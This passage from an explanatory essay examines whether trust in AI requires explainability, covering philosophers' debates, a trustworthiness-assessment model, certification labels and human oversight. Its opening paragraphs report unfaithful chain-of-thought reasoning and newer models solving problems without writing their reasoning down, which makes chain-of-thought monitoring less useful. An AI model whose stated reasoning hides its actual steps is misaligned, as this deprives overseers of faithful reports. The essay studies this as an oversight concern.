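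Concern that models' stated reasoning is often unfaithful in this way goes back some years, and Atf and Lewis cite 2023 work on it by Turpin and colleagues. Many newer models write out a chain of thought, a series of steps towards the answer, before giving the answer itself. This may not solve the problem, because a model can also do part of the work internally without writing it down.

Written reasoning that leaves out steps may be becoming more common. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He adds that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These comparisons do not measure how often a model's stated reasoning is faithful, and a model that can solve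 a problem silently may still write an accurate chain of thought. But as models become able to do more without writing, readers have less reason to assume that the written steps are complete.

Instead of asking a model for its reasons, researchers can examine its internal activity. Lindsey is on the Anthropic team that does this. For years, the team's main aim was to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts people can interpret and describing how those parts interact. In December 2026 he announced that the team now prioritizes work that can help with safety within about 18 months. His reasons include the worry that models' written reasoning will reveal fewer problems in future, and a growing need to investigate why models have misbehaved. A team at Google DeepMind had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

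Some current methods give a partial reading of this activity. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and Anthropic's "Jacobian lens" shows which concepts the model represents in the layers between input and output. The lens averages over many positions in a text, and some positions are noisy enough to spoil the result. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts the model's internal activity into clusters and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning better than the original lens did. They ask readers to treat the result like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting.

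These readings are explanations for specialists rather than ordinary users. Anthropic already uses tools that translate its models' internal activity into text to help monitor them, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

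## 2022 to 2026: whether justified trust needs an explanation

Kästner and colleagues expected explanations to help people gain a justified belief that a system works properly. One objection is that a good track record or a sound test can justify the same belief. Few people think it unreasonable to board a plane without understanding aerodynamics.

### Testing in place of explaining

Several philosophers have defended opaque AI in this way. Buijsman (2026) sets out their arguments and then criticises them in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. Durán and Jongsma hold that doctors may trust a program's chemotherapy doses if the program is reliable, even if nobody can follow its calculations. Their standard of reliability requires more than a high test score. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail it even if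 it did well on a test, because experts don't regard the shape of a face as a sign of criminality.

London adds that doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they work, and that choosing an explainable program over a more accurate one could leave diseases undiagnosed. Krishnan similarly argues that auditors can detect discrimination by comparing a system's outcomes for different groups.

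Durán and Jongsma call their position computational reliabilism, a name that suggests a conflict with the 2021 paper's internalism. Reliabilists usually say that a reliable process can justify a belief even if the believer has no evidence that it is reliable, and internalists deny this. But Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), point out that internalists can accept evidence of reliability as a justification and reject only reliance on an untested process. If Norman, the clairvoyant with no evidence of his gift, had kept a tally of his hunches and found them all correct, he could cite the tally as evidence that they are reliable.

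Internalism therefore gives explanations no advantage over test results, but it does require that the person whose trust is in question know the results. A trial that the developer keeps secret gives an oncologist no grounds for trusting a cancer detector, however well the detector performed.

### Whose trust an explanation supports

Ferrario and Loi define trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring. In their view, explainability fosters trust in AI only if it helps to justify the belief that the system is trustworthy and this belief leads people to check the system less. A physician who stops checking a system's outputs after studying its error patterns could have justified trust. A physician who stops because colleagues praised the system, or because it is easy to use, trusts it without justification. One who believes the system is good but keeps checking it does not trust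 it in this sense.

They then argue that explanations are unlikely to support a physician's trust in this sense. Tests already measure reliability without explanations. Explanations can help developers find faults, but only further testing shows whether the repaired model is better. They say it would be a mistake to put more faith in an explainable model tested on limited data than in an opaque one that has succeeded in a much larger and more varied set of cases. And a physician who studies an explanation to decide whether to accept an output is monitoring the system, which by their definition is the opposite of trusting it.

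The point about monitoring depends largely on how trust is defined. If trust is an attitude, as in the 2021 paper, a physician can check a system's outputs and come to trust it more. Ferrario and Loi reply that only independent tests can justify less checking in future. This returns to their point about reliability, which is stronger but leaves out the limits of testing. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway. Developers find such mistakes only if their tests happen to include the right conditions. A cancer detector tested only on one hospital's scans could pass by learning quirks of that hospital's scanner. An explanation might expose this before another hospital bought the detector.

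Ferrario and Loi's own main example suggests that explanations can be evidence of reliability. A dermatologist and an AI disagree about whether a patient has skin cancer. The dermatologist hesitates to overrule the AI because it has a better average record than doctors with similar experience to hers. An explanation shows that the AI's verdict depended on parts of the image far from the lesion, so the dermatologist rejects the verdict. If such an explanation should lower confidence in a verdict, one that highlights the lesion should raise it a little.

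Some invented figures show how little. Suppose that the AI is right about 90% of images, and that its explanations highlight the lesion for 95% of its correct verdicts and 60% of its wrong ones. The chance that a verdict is right is then:

- lesion highlighted: 0.90 × 0.95 / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.60) ≈ 93%
- lesion not highlighted: 0.90 × 0.05 / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.40) ≈ 53%

The reassuring explanation adds three percentage points and the alarming one subtracts 37. On these figures, Ferrario and Loi are right that explanations are mainly useful for catching errors, but wrong to deny them any role in justifying belief.

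They do give explanations a role in patients' trust. When patients trust medical AI, they are usually trusting a doctor who uses it, and explanations can make this pair more reliable by helping the doctor spot the AI's mistakes. Patients can then trust medical AI partly because they can count on doctors not to trust it completely. Ferrario and Loi add that hospitals can test an algorithm on large amounts of data but can't easily test each doctor who uses it. They therefore suggest that patients take explainability as a sign that the pair is reliable.

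An explanation is a weak sign that trust is justified, since explanations barely improved decisions in the experiments Haag pooled. A hospital that wanted to reassure its patients would do better to test some of its doctors with the system.

### Kinds of trust that suit a machine

In 2025 the journal *Philosophy and Technology* published an exchange on whether trust in AI requires explainability. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argued that some kinds of trust plausibly require it, but that the kinds appropriate for AI do not.

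This argument depends on a common distinction between trust and mere reliance. Durán and Pozzi's survey of the debate, *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (2025), describes trust between people as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill or commitment. People may feel betrayed when a friend reveals a secret, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by a light bulb.

Baron gave examples in a radio interview, ABC's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025). If you trust a friend to look after your cat, you may expect the friend to act out of goodwill or a sense of obligation. That expectation is reasonable only if you have some understanding of why the friend acts. Baron thinks it quite implausible that current AI systems have minds capable of goodwill, so people who trust them in this way are making a mistake. It is more appropriate to use a system without constantly questioning it, or to let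 it make certain decisions, as a client gives a lawyer power of attorney. For this, it is enough to have evidence that the system works well, which people can get by comparing its outputs with the facts.

According to Baron, trust in a system can be justified even if no one could ever explain the system. For example, if you found an alien device in a field that was very good at recommending recipes you like, you could reasonably rely on it after using it successfully for long enough.

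Fan replied in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025) that opacity makes AI systems inappropriate objects of trust. Robertson then argued in *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025) that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. Robertson describes Baron's claim as conditional: people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have "a sound inductive basis", meaning enough past evidence to predict how it will behave.

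Baron and Robertson seem to be right with that condition, but it excludes many systems. The alien device is an easy case because you taste every dish, so you notice its mistakes at once and they do little harm. Feedback is much rarer in court. Past evidence can also go out of date, for example when a company replaces the model behind a chatbot.

Baron's argument doesn't refute the 2021 paper, which recommends explainability only as an aid. Baron agrees that explanations make it easier to rely on a system. The alien device could also meet the 2021 paper's definition of trustworthiness, since its user can remember the good recipes. But Baron's argument contradicts Kästner's remark, in Saarland University's announcement, that trust in AI systems requires understanding their decisions.

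There may be other reasons to demand explanations. In the interview, Baron says that someone who receives a large debt notice from the government needs an explanation to challenge it. An accurate system can still get this person's debt wrong, and its track record won't help them show that it did.

Buijsman asks when people are justified in using an opaque system, rather than when they are justified in believing its outputs. He argues that even if only results matter, accuracy is not enough, because people often use accurate systems badly. In one experiment he cites, people tried to identify deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% with help from an AI that was right 86% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when the AI disagreed. In another, 181 recruiters assessed job applicants, and those with an 85% accurate AI put in less effort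 and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one.

These experiments show that a system's accuracy can be a poor guide to the quality of the decisions people make with it. They don't show that explanations would help, and Buijsman accepts that current explanations typically fall short. He recommends limiting opaque AI to supporting roles, in which people can explain the final decision without referring to the AI.

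### How people judge a system from cues

Langer and Sterz, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, later helped develop a broader account of how people judge whether a system is trustworthy. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) calls this account the Trustworthiness Assessment Model. The model adapts psychological research on how people judge one another's personalities. People can't observe extraversion directly, for example, so they infer it from cues such as talkativeness or colourful clothes.

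In the model, a system's actual trustworthiness is how well it fits a person's standards for a particular task at a particular time. People can't observe this directly, so they infer it from cues such as test results, explanations, certificates, a company's logo and colleagues' opinions. The result is the system's perceived trustworthiness, and the assessment is accurate if this matches its actual trustworthiness.

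One of the paper's examples is a program that detects melanoma, a type of skin cancer. The program is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin. A person with light skin and a person with dark skin both require 90% accuracy, so the program meets the standard only for the person with light skin.

Suppose four fifths of the images in the developer's test showed light skin. The program's overall accuracy would then be 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%. If the developer published only this figure, both people might conclude that the program was good enough for them, and the person with dark skin would be wrong.

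Schlicker and colleagues say that for an accurate assessment, cues must be relevant and available, and the person must detect them and use them well. Each condition could fail here. The overall figure is less relevant to a patient with dark skin than the figure for dark skin, which the developer may not have made available. If it is in an appendix, the patient may not detect it. A patient who finds it may still use it badly, for instance by giving more weight to a friend's good experience with the program. Schlicker and colleagues cite research suggesting that a few experiences of their own often influence laypeople more than large-scale tests do. So even where a test would justify trust without an explanation, people may not trust the system accordingly.

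The model also helps to describe the experiments on explanations. The random words in Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment were irrelevant cues. The bar charts in Hunsicker and colleagues' hiring experiment contained relevant cues, but participants either did not detect them or did not use them well.

A favourable assessment does not always lead to trust. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that each person has a threshold the assessment must reach, which depends partly on their general readiness to trust. This could explain the case of the elderly driver in the 2021 paper. Schlicker and colleagues also recommend measuring perceived trustworthiness and trust separately. One widely used questionnaire on trust in automation combines the two. It also includes questions about familiarity with the system, although people can trust a system they have never used.

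Schlicker and colleagues present no data to test their theoretical model. They acknowledge that some parts of it are hard to measure, because people may not know which cues they used or be able to state their standards.

### What changed after 2021

Under the 2021 definition, the cancer detector was trustworthy to its engineer but not to the uninformed oncologist. In the new model, it is equally trustworthy for both if they have the same standards and use it for the same task, but the oncologist can't tell whether it is trustworthy. This use of "trustworthy" is closer to the word's ordinary meaning.

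Justification now applies to the person's assessment instead of the system's trustworthiness. Schlicker and colleagues call an assessment justified if the person makes appropriate use of the available cues they detected. Such an assessment can still be inaccurate. The patient with dark skin who saw only the 92% figure judged reasonably but got it wrong, and the remedy is to publish better figures rather than blame the patient. But the definition seems too lenient towards someone who never opened the manual, since it requires only that they make good use of what they noticed.

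In the new model, trustworthiness still depends on the person, but through their standards rather than their evidence. Schlicker and colleagues accept that people can therefore make a system more trustworthy, relative to themselves, by lowering their standards. This is a problem for the 2021 paper's case of the racist court system, which might now be trustworthy relative to a judge who does not care about racism. Schlicker and colleagues say standards are not arbitrary, because they draw on a shared understanding of trustworthiness, but this doesn't guarantee that every judge's standards are decent. It seems better to ask whether the system also meets the defendant's standards.

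Explanations also have a smaller role in the new model. The 2021 paper proposed them as the main way for people to gain justification. Now they are one kind of cue among many, useful only if they meet the same conditions as the others. Only two of the original six authors worked on the new model, so it isn't evidence that the whole group changed its mind.

Kästner has also become more critical of the research field. The abstract of her 2025 talk, *Responsible AI* (Kästner 2025), describes the idea that explaining opaque systems will help make them safe, trustworthy and fair, and says this reasoning "has led to a veritable XAI-hype". The talk extended her criticism to the 2021 paper's recommendation to use explanations to help make systems trustworthy, or at least to exaggerated versions of it. She had not given up on explanations, since she also planned to suggest research that might overcome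 the limitations of current methods.

### What a "trustworthy AI" label can tell a buyer

Most people can't test an AI system themselves, so they depend on others' judgements. Schlicker and colleagues describe how these judgements spread. For example, a developer tests a system and reports its accuracy. A certifier examines the system and the report and issues a label. A manager sees the label, buys the system and praises it to the staff. Each person judges the system by their own standards and passes on only part of what they know. A dishonest or careless early judgement can mislead everyone who later relies on it.

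A "trustworthy AI" label can show a buyer that a certifier has checked the system against a list of requirements. This saves the buyer a lot of work, and the label may be good evidence if the certifier is competent and honest. But it doesn't show whether the requirements match the buyer's needs. For example, a certifier might approve the melanoma program for its 92% overall accuracy, but a clinic whose patients mostly have dark skin would be wrong to be reassured by the label.

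Buyers may also disagree with a certifier without realising it. In another of Schlicker and colleagues' examples, two people agree that a system should be fair, but one means that it should treat everyone equally and the other that people who contribute more should receive more. The researchers recommend that certifiers publish a summary of the standards behind each label. They also suggest an expiry date for some cues, such as performance figures. If a virus mutates, for example, a program that detects it may no longer be as accurate as documented.

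*Beyond Explainability* (2025) proposes a policy along these lines for systems that perform well but are hard to explain. It recommends testing them before and after release, with third-party audits and common standards. This would give buyers better evidence than a promise of explainability, provided the auditors report results for the groups and tasks buyers care about.

### What human oversight requires

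The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires effective human oversight of AI in high-risk uses. According to Schlicker and colleagues, overseers must therefore be able to tell reliably enough when to accept an output and when to reject it. Neither a label nor a track record is enough for this. Knowing that a system is right 95% of the time may justify using it, but it doesn't show which outputs are wrong.

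Overseers therefore need cues about individual outputs. The case for explanations is strongest here, where the objection from track records has the least force. An explanation can show that a particular verdict depended on the wrong part of an image. Other cues can also help, such as a warning that the system is uncertain about a case.

However, the hiring experiment and others like it give little reason to think that explanations alone will make oversight effective. Schlicker and colleagues suggest training users to recognise the signs of a failing system, for example by deliberately showing them wrong outputs. An organisation could test its overseers the same way, by mixing known errors into the outputs and counting how many they reject.
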